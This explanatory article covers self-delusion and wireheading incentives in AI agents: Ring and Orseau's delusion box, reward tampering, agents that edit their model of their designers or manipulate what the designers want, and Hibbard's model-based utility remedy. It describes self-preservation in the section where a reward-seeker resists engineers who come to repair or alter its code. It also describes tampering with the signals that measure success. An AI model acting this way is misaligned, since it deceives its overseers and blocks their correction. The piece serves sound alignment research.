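# Self-delusion incentives for agents whose goals are defined over their own beliefs

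## What does it mean for an agent's goal to be about its own beliefs?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses the one it scores highest. Self-delusion occurs when such an agent acts in a way that makes its observations or beliefs more favourable but less accurate, like a driver bending the needle of a fuel gauge towards "full". In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau formalised this problem with the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. They argued that three of the four kinds of agent they examined have no inherent interest in their surroundings, "only in some inner value".

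The incentive for self-delusion matters a good deal for one natural safety proposal, which is to build a powerful machine to do whatever it believes its designers want.

Giving a machine the goal of doing what its designers want, and letting it learn what that is, has several advantages. Designers who write a goal out by hand tend to leave something out. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) describes a content recommender whose makers intend it to benefit users but never define "benefit", and instead measure the time people spend on the platform. Material that leaves users angry or misinformed can then score well because it holds their attention. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe the general difficulty in *Embedded Agency*. People do not know what they want, and optimization amplifies slight differences between what they say they want and what they really want. A machine more intelligent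 than its makers could use that intelligence to try to work out what they wanted. Muehlhauser and Helm describe the proposal as programming the machine's goal system "to want what we want", and they acknowledge that it may be the only lasting solution. The designers also don't have to get everything right at the start, since the machine can keep learning about them while it works.

The trouble lies in the word "believes", and seeing it takes some vocabulary.

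### The parts of an agent

The textbook section *2.1 Agents and Environments* gives the example of a program that buys a household's toilet paper. Each day the program observes the price and the number of rolls in stock, then orders some number of rolls, often zero. Its history is the full sequence of its actions and observations so far. It might buy four dozen rolls whenever fewer than five dozen remain and the price is below 90 per cent of the average over the last 20 days. To follow this rule, it needs to store only the recent prices or, to save memory, a running estimate of their average, rather than its whole history. The information it keeps is its belief state, a summary of what it currently takes to be true of the world.

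More capable agents also have a world model, a learned account of how their surroundings work and what state those surroundings are in. Levine writes the model as two rules. One relates states of the world to the observations they produce, and the other gives the probability of each next state after each action. The agent updates its belief state in two steps. First it predicts the effect of its last action. If it ordered twelve rolls, it expects the cupboard to hold twelve more. Then it corrects that prediction using the new observation. If the stock reading has not risen, it shifts its belief towards the possibility that the shop had run out. The model can be wrong. Levine's example is a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the destination, so it sets a pizza down in traffic.

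The utility function assigns a number to each possible course of events, and the agent tries to make that number as large as it can. For each available action, the agent takes the futures its world model predicts, weights the utility of each by its probability, and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. Authors differ over what the function takes as input. Ring and Orseau's function takes a history, meaning actions and observations only, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Levine's takes a complete trajectory, which also includes the hidden states of the world. The difference matters because a function that depends only on stock readings gives the same number to a full cupboard and to one whose sensor is jammed at "full".

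### Four things a goal can be about

Suppose the household never wants to run out. The easiest way for a programmer to specify that goal is to define utility over the agent's observations, so that utility is high when the stock reading is high. *Universal agents and utility functions* describes an agent with this kind of goal as watching bars on a screen and wanting them as high as possible, with no way of connecting them to anything in its environment. Jamming the sensor at "full" with a strip of tape satisfies the goal as well as a delivery does. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. This is usually called wireheading, which means taking control of the signal that measures success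 instead of achieving what it was meant to measure. The word goes back to experiments by Olds and Milner in 1954. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) recounts that rats in those experiments, with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres, stimulated themselves compulsively instead of pursuing food.

To discourage an agent from tampering with its sensor, a programmer may define the agent's goal over its beliefs about the world, so that utility is high when the agent believes the cupboard is full. Putting tape over the sensor is then a poor plan, because an agent that remembers doing so will stop trusting the sensor. But the agent can still raise its utility by changing its memory or the rules for updating that memory from new readings.

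To build an agent that does what its designers want, a programmer can have it score outcomes using the part of its world model that describes what they want. The score then depends on two of the agent's beliefs, one about what happened and one about what the designers wanted to happen, and changing either can raise it. Some formal versions of this proposal keep the two beliefs separate. In an assistance game, for example, a machine helps a person while learning what that person wants. It forms its own beliefs about the state of the world and infers only the person's preferences from their choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that a machine and a human with the same preferences may still decide differently because they believe different things.

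A goal can also be about things outside the agent, such as the rolls in the cupboard or what the people in the house actually want. The agent can only estimate these things, and a programmer cannot refer to them in code as easily as to a sensor reading. Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent meant to learn what humans want would robustly identify the humans.

### Using beliefs, and having goals about them

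An agent can have a goal about the world even though it only ever acts on its beliefs. Every agent described so far uses its beliefs to estimate how well it is doing, but this alone does not make its goal about those beliefs. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight and silent. He uses an internal model to judge that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs themselves, he acts to avoid delusions that would keep him from having an accurate model of their state. A man whose goal was to *believe* his dogs were happy would not have this reason to avoid delusion, and might welcome it. The pizza drone's goal is like Hibbard's. The drone is wrong about the highway, but it gains nothing from the error, and a corrected map would help it achieve its goal.

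In ordinary conditions these two kinds of goal are very hard to tell apart, because an agent that updates by the rules of probability expects its later belief, on average, to equal its present one, whatever evidence it gathers. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.6 probability that a parcel has arrived, and can telephone to find out. After the call it will believe either that the parcel is there (probability 1) or that it is not (probability 0). It expects the first result with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, so its average later belief is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, the same as before the call. An agent that wants the parcel to arrive and an agent that wants to believe it has arrived will therefore value the call equally. They will also agree about sending a courier, which raises the chance of arrival and the expected later belief by the same amount.

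A goal about the world and a goal about the agent's own beliefs diverge when some action can change the belief without evidence. If the agent can write "arrived" into its own memory, doing so raises its later belief that the parcel has arrived to 1, while the chance that the parcel is there stays at 0.6. Designers who test an agent only where it has no such action therefore learn little about which goal they have given it.

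"Do whatever you believe your designers want" has the same two readings. In the first, the agent aims to do what its designers want and uses its beliefs to work out what that is. In the second, it aims to get a favourable output from its own model of the designers. Someone who writes this instruction almost certainly means the first, but could easily build an agent that follows the second.

### Three standards, three choices

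A value learner, an agent that is uncertain which utility function is correct and updates its view on evidence, can be built so that its goal is about its own beliefs. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone bringing a sandwich to someone who may be at home or at work. The drone should change its aim once it learns where the person is. To choose an action, the agent described there considers every possible future history and scores each one using the beliefs about the correct utility function that it would hold if that history occurred. This method, later-model scoring, lets the drone plan for what it will learn, but it also bases the scores on a model that the agent's own actions may have altered.

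Consider an agent whose designers want a full index of an archive of handwritten letters. It has three plans.

- Plan A is to do the job, though not perfectly, since some of the handwriting is beyond it.
- Plan B is to edit its model of the designers until the model reports that they want the archive left alone, and then to stop work.
- Plan C is to persuade the designers that a list of box numbers is all anybody needs, and to deliver the list. The persuasion works, and they sincerely come to want it.

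The agent predicts the results of each plan correctly. The scores below are invented for illustration and run from 0 to 1.

| Standard that does the scoring | A: do the job | B: edit the model | C: persuade the designers | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's later model of the designers | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.95 | B |
| What the designers actually want later | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.95 | C |
| The agent's current model of what they want now | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | A |

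An agent that uses its later model to score outcomes picks B. While planning, it knows that the letters will stay unindexed and that the designers will be annoyed. It picks B anyway because it wants the highest score from its later model, and it knows the edited model will give that score to this outcome.

Scoring by what the designers actually want later rules out B, because editing a file inside the machine doesn't change the designers, who still want an index and don't have one. C now scores highest, at 0.95, because the designers end up content with a box list. An honest but imperfect index would have scored 0.7.

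Under current-model scoring, an agent judges possible futures by its current model of what its designers want now. Only this standard favours doing the work. People do something like it. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, explains that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he can foresee that addiction would stop him valuing his health and his wife, which he values now. A weakness of the standard is that designers sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and a result that suits their new view may then score badly.

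Under B, the later model disagrees with the later designers, 1.0 against 0.1, so the model has become false. Under C, they agree at 0.95, so the model is accurate, but what the designers want later differs from what they want now, 0.95 against 0.2. Corrupting a model and influencing the people it describes are therefore different problems, and fixing one may not fix the other. If an engineer locks the agent's memory so that B becomes impossible, the later-model agent moves to its next-best plan, C, and tries to change what the designers want instead of going back to indexing letters.

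Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar progression, in which "anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." An agent rewarded through a button has reason to seize the button. If the designers build the button into the agent as a sealed box and tell the agent to get high output from it, the agent has reason to break into the box. If they locate value in human beings instead, the agent may have reason to change people, for instance with a drug that makes them care only about taking it.

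Either bad plan can have a higher expected score than honest work without being certain to succeed. Suppose a failed attempt leaves the archive in the same poor state and the standard unchanged, so that it earns 0.1 for B and 0.2 for C. If B succeeds with probability *p*, its expected score under the later model is 0.1 + 0.9*p*, which exceeds the 0.7 for honest work when *p* is above two-thirds. For C, the expected score under the designers' later wants is 0.2 + 0.75*p*, and the threshold happens to be the same.

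B and C can be harder to tell apart in practice. Demski and Garrabrant compare a machine helping humans to an adult helping a toddler, who can seem to want almost anything if the adult sets up the questions in the right way. If the questions change only the toddler's answers, the adult gets a false picture of what the toddler wants, which is another way to reach B. If they change what the toddler wants, it is C. Technical terms do not always distinguish the two. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines "feedback tampering" as influencing the users who train a learned reward model. It lists this as one form of reward tampering, the general term for improperly changing a reward function, the feedback that trains it or the information it receives. The definition of feedback tampering covers both an agent that tricks those users into pressing "approve" and one that changes what they want so that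 they approve.

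## Which agents would choose to falsify their own observations?

In the archive example, an agent raised its score by editing its model of the designers. Ring and Orseau studied a simpler kind of agent, which computes its utility from its observations, and asked whether it would falsify those observations if it could. They argued that agents seeking reward, a goal, or correct predictions would, but that an agent seeking knowledge would mostly leave its observations alone.

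### The agent and the box

Ring and Orseau based their agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a machine that learns to collect rewards. No computer program can compute AIXI exactly. They accept this because only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, and that guarantee helps in working out the limits of agents people could build.

Each agent has a prior, a utility function and a horizon function. The prior, ρ, assigns a probability to every environment that a computer could simulate, before the agent has observed anything. Each environment is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations. In AIXI's version, a program *n* bits long gets probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program starts at 1/1,024 and a 12-bit program at 1/4,096.

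When an observation contradicts a program, the agent discards the program. The probability of a history, ρ(h), is the total prior probability of the programs consistent with it. Suppose there are three programs, with priors of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and only the first predicts that a bell will ring. If the bell doesn't ring, ρ(h) falls from 1 to 1/2, and each remaining program has a 1/2 probability of being the true environment.

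The utility function *u* scores the history at each step. The horizon function *w*(t, k) sets how much the utility at a future step k counts for an agent that is planning at step t. The agent then works out values like this:

v(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + max over a of v(ha)

v(ha) = sum over o of ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

Here |h| is the length of the history, ha is the history followed by an action, and hao adds the next observation. In the first line, the value of a history is its weighted utility plus the value of the best action after it. In the second, the value of an action is the usual probability-weighted average over the possible next observations, and the agent takes the action with the highest value.

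Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment produces an observation. The box then applies a function *d*, which maps observations to observations, and the agent receives the result. The agent writes *d* itself, because each of its actions includes both a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. At the start, the box passes every observation through unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts and has to learn this by experiment.

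The agents differ only in their utility and horizon functions. Ring and Orseau's own name for the reward-seeking agent is the reinforcement-learning agent.

| Agent | Utility at each step | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward, from 0 to 1, that arrives as part of the observation | A fixed number of coming steps, all equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step where the observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | All of them, each counting half as much as the one before |
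| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the observation correctly, otherwise 0 | A fixed number of coming steps, all equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), which rises towards 0 as the agent rules environments out | One step only, a fixed distance ahead |

### How sure the reward-seeker has to be

The reward is part of the observation, so the reward-seeking agent can program the box to replace the reward with 1, the maximum. Only doubt about whether the box exists could stop it.

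Let P be the agent's probability that there is a box, and let r be the average reward it expects per step if there is one and it doesn't use it. Using the box yields 1 per step if the box exists and, at worst, nothing if it doesn't, so the average is at least P. For leaving the box alone, Ring and Orseau make the most generous assumption they can, which is that a world with no box pays the full reward of 1. The average is then at most

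P · r + (1 − P) · 1 = 1 − P(1 − r).

Using the box is certainly better once P exceeds 1 − P(1 − r), which rearranges to

P > 1/(2 − r).

With r = 0.5, the agent uses the box once it is about 67 per cent sure that the box exists. With r = 0.9, it must be about 91 per cent sure. An agent that already does well by honest work needs more confidence before giving it up, but as long as r is below 1, some level of confidence short of certainty is enough.

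The formula gives the latest point at which the agent will switch. If worlds without a box also yield only r, leaving the box alone is worth r, and the agent switches earlier, as soon as P exceeds r. For r = 0.5, it switches at 50 per cent confidence instead of 67.

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to push P as high as the argument needs, but not every agent would explore that much. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents in small grid worlds, includes an agent whose prior makes it very probable that the squares around it are traps. It would lose 5 points a step forever in a trap but loses only 1 by waiting, so it stays in its corner for the whole run and never learns that there are no traps. An agent whose prior made tampering with its own inputs look similarly dangerous might never discover the box. That would be a lucky result of its prior,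 though, and nothing in its goal would stop it from falsifying its observations.

The same software includes something close to a delusion box. One tile in the grid lets the agent rewrite its sensors so that every later observation carries a reward of about 10¹⁶. The agent plans six steps ahead. While the sensor-rewriting tile is more than six steps away, the agent behaves as its designers would hope and searches for the tile that dispenses ordinary rewards. Once the sensor-rewriting tile is within range, the agent gives up the search and heads straight for it. After that, every action is equally good, and the agent does nothing useful again. Because the tile's reward is so large, the demonstration illustrates the argument more than it tests it. Ring and Orseau cap rewards at 1, so their agent needs to be fairly confident, whereas a reward of 10¹⁶ would be worth pursuing even with a very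 small chance of success. The agent in the demonstration was also built to maximise reward, so its behaviour doesn't show whether trained systems seek reward at all.

Ring and Orseau add in a footnote that the problem would remain with a Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. This makes sense, because requiring proof that a change brings more reward wouldn't stop an agent whose best source of reward is the delusion box.

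### Agents that have to blind themselves

The goal-seeking agent, by contrast, uses the box because faking the evidence is quicker. Suppose a courier robot's goal is to see a picture of a parcel on the right doorstep. The box can produce that picture in one step, while walking to the doorstep takes six. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so using the box is worth at least P · 2⁻¹ and walking is worth at most 2⁻⁶. The robot therefore uses the box if P exceeds 2⁻⁵, or about 3 per cent.

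The general threshold is 2 raised to the power of (steps to fake the goal − steps to reach it), and it depends heavily on the discounting. If the robot's utility fell by only 1 per cent with each step of delay, it would have reason to cheat for the same five-step saving only above 95 per cent confidence. If reaching the goal took as many steps as faking it, the threshold would be 1, and the robot would have no reason to cheat by this argument.

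The prediction-seeking agent would choose to falsify its observations, because the observations it writes itself are the easiest to predict. A good predictor makes roughly −log₂ ρ(q) errors before it settles on the true environment q, where ρ(q) is the prior probability of q, because each error eliminates at least half of the remaining probability. Suppose the true environment has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and all the environments that contain a delusion box have a combined prior of 2⁻²⁰. The agent would need about 1,000 errors to learn its environment fully, but only about 20 to become confident that it has a box. It could then program the box to show only zeros, which it can predict without further errors.

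The reward-seeker can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of its observation intact, so it still receives accurate information about the world. The courier robot and the predictor lose that information, because the robot has to replace the view from its camera and the predictor has to replace whatever it would have been predicting. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker to a human drug user, but note that it can still reason and take in information. They consider the courier robot and the predictor closer to the human case.

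### Why the knowledge-seeker abstains

The knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many possible environments as it can, and programming a box to control its own observations doesn't help it do that. Suppose there are eight equally probable environments, all containing a box. If the agent programs the box to show zeros, all eight predict zeros, so it rules out none of them. ρ(h), the total prior probability of the remaining environments, stays at 1, and the agent's utility stays at −1. If it instead observes the inner environment and each observation eliminates half of the remaining candidates, then after three observations ρ(h) falls to 1/8 and the agent's utility rises to −1/8.

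Ring and Orseau argue only that an idealised knowledge-seeker, one that already knows the true environment when it plans, won't use the delusion box consistently, so it could still try the box now and then. They expect a knowledge-seeker that has to learn the environment to behave similarly.

Ring and Orseau's argument depends on the box being unable to produce anything the agent can't foresee. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states explicitly that the knowledge-seeker may prefer the world to the box if the box's programs can't generate random observations and the agent can't already predict the world. The argument fails if the box has a source of random bits. Every candidate environment in Ring and Orseau's model is a deterministic program, so each random bit rules out programs that hold about half of the remaining probability. Ten bits cut ρ(h) by a factor of about a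 thousand, and the agent's utility rises just as it would after ten discoveries.

The same weakness appears without any box. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that an agent which seeks unpredictable observations works badly in a world with random events, because noise distracts it from distinguishing between possible environments. It would watch a television tuned to static indefinitely. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) fixed this with an agent that values an observation by how much it changes the agent's beliefs about which environment is the true one. If the agent already believes that a coin is fair, another toss has no value because it doesn't change those beliefs. They showed that this agent doesn't treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict the consequences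 even of actions it never takes.

In the grid worlds of *AIXIjs*, the repaired agent behaves very differently from the reward-seeker. In one run, it reaches the reward-dispensing tile at step 72 and keeps exploring because it hasn't yet visited several other tiles. At step 200, long after visiting every tile it can reach, it is still exploring because its beliefs are still slightly uncertain.

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeker might be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. It doesn't depend on external rewards, so it has no reward signal to seize. Orseau (2011) proved in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that, for a class of horizon functions, its behaviour approaches the best possible over time, whereas AIXI can settle into poor habits. The agent avoids self-delusion because its goal is to learn, but that goal takes no account of what its designers want,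 and most of the jobs people want done are not about learning. It wouldn't index an archive of letters once it could predict what was in them, and it might take the archive apart if that taught it something. Hibbard objects that it would still have reason to protect itself and gather resources, as an agent with almost any other goal would.

### How firm are these arguments?

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", reserving the words "theorem" and "proof" for something more rigorous. Hibbard agrees that the arguments about the three agents that use the box "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". The reward-seeker's threshold follows from the two bounds by simple arithmetic. The argument about the prediction-seeker is looser because it relies on an approximate count of errors and assumes that the agent will use the box as soon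 as it believes in it.

Hibbard points out that the arguments hold for any prior over histories, not just AIXI's, which favors short programs, so a designer can't remove the incentive by giving the agent better beliefs about the world. The arguments rely on the fact that all three agents that use the box compute their utility from what they observe, which the box controls. Hibbard proposed computing utility from a learned model of the world instead.

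### What the box-user has to fear

So far the agent has nothing to lose by using the box, because nothing in the world can harm it. Ring and Orseau next made the agent mortal by letting the environment change its code. In their companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), the environment could read the code. The code sits in the inner environment, and an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs it. At each step the agent outputs a program for the box, an ordinary action and a proposal for its own next code. The environment returns an observation and the code that will actually run next.

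For comparison, they defined a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at every step where its code matches the original and 0 otherwise. It benefits from exploring to the extent that knowledge helps it avoid danger, but in some environments it will stop exploring for good. Suppose that pressing a certain button deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. Once the agent thinks this is likely enough, it will never press the button again, so it will never find out if the button later becomes harmless.

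Ring and Orseau's main result is that, in a special case, the best possible reward-seeker with a delusion box behaves exactly like the best possible survival agent. In this case, the environment can replace the agent's code only with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and always sets the box to output 0. The agent can also still receive full information about the inner environment while the box supplies its reward.

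As long as its original code is running, the agent sets the box to give a reward of 1, since anything less would not be optimal. If the simpleton is running instead, the reward is 0. The agent therefore gets a reward of 1 at exactly the steps where its code is intact, which are the steps the survival agent counts. With the same utility and horizon, the two agents make the same choices.

Once a reward-seeker has found the box, its reward is as high as it can be, and its only remaining task is to keep it there. It can still see, so it can watch for anyone who might alter its code. It has every reason to stop them, including an engineer who comes to repair it because it has stopped working.

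The result depends on what the replacement code would do. If the environment could install a trivial program that only set the box to 1 forever, the original agent would lose no reward and would have no reason to resist. The agent protects its own code only when the likely replacements would cut off its reward. Ring and Orseau think their special case has a more general meaning. They didn't prove this, but it is plausible because most changes to an agent's code, accidental or deliberate, would not keep the box at full reward.

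The agents that blind themselves are in a worse position. A prediction-seeker has to look at the world to notice danger, but looking leads to prediction errors. Ring and Orseau call this a "cruel dilemma". A goal-seeker may first look for a safe place in the inner environment and use the box there. They suggest it might make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. It could also pursue its goal without the box, depending on what the goal is and how dangerous it would be to pursue.

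The knowledge-seeker also tries to stay intact, since a simpleton would learn nothing, and the threat of death makes it more timid. But it doesn't become a mere survival agent. To show why, Ring and Orseau consider a close relative that gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation surprises it. This agent must stay intact to be surprised, but it must also look for surprises, because staying intact doesn't guarantee them.

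### Putting the agent inside its world

Ring and Orseau wanted to move away from the usual assumption that an agent exists outside its environment, and partly succeeded. Their mortal agent can foresee changes to its own code, which AIXI can't do. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, liken AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating him. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. A robot built on AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it plans its actions but never learns to predict them.

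In the 2011 model, the computer that runs the agent's code is still outside the world, is infinitely fast and cannot be harmed. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this outside computer. Instead, the environment computes the agent, can modify it, and limits it in space and time. In the most extreme version, the agent is just a collection of bits in the environment's memory. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this approach seems to capture all the problems of being part of the world, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

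Wyeth and Hutter tried the most direct repair, a "joint AIXI" that treats its own actions, like its observations, as part of the sequence it is trying to explain. Researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail. Wyeth and Hutter found a failure in a very simple environment, one that repeats the agent's last action back to it. For certain sequences of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule. No program among the agent's hypotheses generates those actions, so the agent can't find a good explanation of the whole sequence, even though the observations are easy to predict from the actions.

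They also proved that if the agent rescales AIXI's probabilities to add up to 1, it learns to predict any deterministic environment of the kind they consider, whatever actions it takes. Without rescaling, the probabilities don't quite add up to 1, because some programs stop producing output. We don't yet know whether this result extends to environments with chance in them. Nor do we know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the troublesome actions in practice, since the earlier proof assumes that an adversary picks them.

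The approach that Wyeth and Hutter rate most highly uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. An agent with this oracle can form hypotheses about itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes that contain them, and predict their own actions as well as their observations. An agent's predictions converge on the truth if the true universe is among its hypotheses, and Meulemans and colleagues construct a set of hypotheses for which this condition holds.

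But an agent that has to predict itself may not trust itself. Wyeth describes an agent that swims very well and wants to cross from one island to another. It may refuse to jump in because it isn't sure it will choose to swim once it is in the water. He offered a theorem that an agent with enough self-trust acts almost as well as possible, but later marked the theorem as broken.

All of this work makes the setting of the 2011 arguments more precise but doesn't yet redo the arguments. Wyeth and Hutter's theorems are about whether an agent inside a world can learn to predict that world, and don't cover what the agent would do if it found a delusion box. The agents that use reflective oracles still have unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how such an agent would treat the chance to improve itself. *Announcing AIXI Labs*, which argues for a safety laboratory focused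 on AIXI, lists as an open question how best to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve.

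## Does basing the goal on a learned model of the world remove the incentive?

Three of Ring and Orseau's agents use the delusion box because it controls everything their utility depends on. Hibbard proposed to remove this dependence by having the agent first infer a model of the world from its actions and observations, then compute utility from the states of that model. In his examples, an agent built this way has no reason to falsify its observations. The remedy depends on the model staying accurate and on the utility function identifying the right things in it.

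### From observations to hidden states

Hibbard's agent looks for the single program that best explains its history. For each candidate, it multiplies the probability that the program would produce the history by the program's prior, which halves with every extra bit of length. Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 produces it with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, while a fair coin produces it with probability 0.125. If the coin program is one bit shorter, its prior is twice as high, so the agent prefers it until more data come in.

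The agent then scores a history h using the best program, q:

u(h) = sum over z of P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here z is one possible history of the program's hidden states, and u_q is the utility of h and z together. If a full cupboard has utility 1 and an empty one has utility 0, and the agent is 90 per cent sure the cupboard is full, the score is 0.9.

The history has to include the agent's actions, because an agent that considered only its observations couldn't tell whether a delivery had made the sensor read "full" or it had taped the sensor there itself.

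### A variable the agent never sees

Hibbard's first example is a small world with three variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, each of which is either true (1) or false (0). They change at every step by these rules:

- *s* becomes 1 if exactly one of the previous *r* and *v* was 1, and otherwise becomes 0. This rule holds with probability 0.99, and the rest of the time *s* takes the opposite value.
- *r* copies the previous value of *s*.
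- *v* copies the previous value of *r*.

The agent sees *s* and *v* but never *r*. It can overwrite both readings with any values, which gives it a simple delusion box. At each step it also guesses the value of *r*, and its utility is 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. Its actions do not affect *s*, *v* or *r*.

As long as *s* follows its usual rule, the variables either all stay at 0 or repeat this cycle:

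| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* (seen) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *r* (never seen) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *v* (seen) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent doesn't know the rules at first and learns them during a training period. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard suggests that it could use the knowledge-seeking agent's utility function then.

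The agent can tell from its readings that they depend on something it doesn't observe. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to track a cycle of seven. If the agent overwrites its readings for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes at the point it would have reached anyway, so something other than the readings must have tracked its position. Hibbard wrote a program to test 1,458 candidate sets of rules of the simplest possible form, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. He argues that an agent with enough training is very likely to learn them, though a run of coincidences could still mislead it.

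After training, the agent switches to its permanent utility function. The designers can't name *r* in advance because the agent hasn't yet learned a model that contains it. Instead, they describe *r* as the environment variable the agent doesn't observe, and the agent matches this description to *r* in its model.

The expected utility of a guess is the probability that it is right. If the agent gives *r* = 1 a probability of 0.8, guessing 1 is worth 0.8 and guessing 0 is worth 0.2. If it considers both values equally likely, either guess is worth 0.5.

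An agent that leaves its readings alone can guess *r* correctly every time, because *r* copies the previous *s*, which the agent has just seen. Hibbard's book gives this agent's accuracy as 0.99, but that is the figure for an agent that has to guess before seeing that value of *s*.

If the agent overwrites its readings for one step, it has to work out the missing *s* from earlier readings, and its next guess is right with probability 0.99. If it keeps overwriting them, it can continue the cycle from memory, but it can't tell when *s* has broken the usual rule, so the errors build up. Under these rules, its guesses are right about 96 per cent of the time after 7 steps, 72 per cent after 70 and 51 per cent after 350, approaching the 50 per cent it would get by chance.

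Overwriting the readings doesn't make up for this loss. The agent can make *s* appear to be 1 at every step, but this doesn't change *r*, and the agent knows it wrote the 1s itself. It therefore leaves the readings alone.

### Losing the reason to cheat, and gaining a reason not to

The agent in the example gains nothing by falsifying its readings. This holds for other goals about the world too, because an agent that updates by the rules of probability can't expect to become more confident that the cupboard is full by covering its own sensor. Falsifying the readings also leaves the agent worse off, but only if it would have used the information.

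In Hibbard's second example, *s* keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random, and the agent gets a utility of 1 for predicting the next value correctly. If the agent watches *s*, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it always overwrites its reading, the average falls to 0.5. Hibbard concludes that the agent won't delude itself, but the agent needs to look only once after each change. It could overwrite the other three readings in every four without lowering its average utility, so it has no reason either to overwrite them or to avoid doing so.

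Hibbard acknowledges this limit for deterministic worlds. An agent with an accurate model of such a world can predict everything without observing it, so his argument no longer shows that the agent has a reason to keep its observations accurate. He replies in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that our universe is random and no agent will ever predict it perfectly. This reply is only partly convincing, because randomness gives the agent a reason to observe accurately only where it affects the agent's task. The second example contains plenty of randomness, and the agent can still ignore most of its readings.

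### What the designers have to supply

Hibbard also says that he offers examples and doesn't prove that any broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion. His approach requires the designers to know something about the world beforehand. They know everything about chess, so they can program the model themselves. If they know nothing about an environment, they can't define a utility function over the model at all. The physical world falls in between, so they have to write descriptions that the agent can match to parts of its learned model. In Hibbard's example, utility is 1 "when John Smith is healthy", and the agent has to find John Smith in its model and then find his health.

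A description may match nothing in the model, or several things. In the first example, "the variable that is not observed" works because there is exactly one such variable. Hibbard assumes that algorithms for this matching exist but does not give the details. That is a large assumption, because the matching connects the agent's goal to what its designers meant.

The model also has to be accurate. Hibbard responds to this worry in his 2013 note, arguing that an agent with a bad model will have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself in the head while trying to dry its hair.

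But a model can predict observations well and still be wrong about what matters to the designers. A commenter on *save the princess a tale of aixi and utility*, a post about giving AIXI a utility function, raises this problem for worlds too complex for any of the agent's programs to describe fully. The agent then has to evaluate its utility on approximations that it selected for predicting its sensory inputs, not for getting the utility right. A model might predict every reading from John Smith's heart monitor but misrepresent the rest of his health.

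### Fake diamonds on the camera

Everitt and colleagues later worked out more general conditions for Hibbard's idea to succeed. They ask what information should go into the reward function, the program that gives the agent a reward at each step.

Their example is a small grid in which an agent is supposed to push a diamond into a goal area. The agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. Another tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view each time the agent visits it. The fake diamonds stay in view wherever the agent goes, but if it tries to add a fifth, they all disappear. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with four fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

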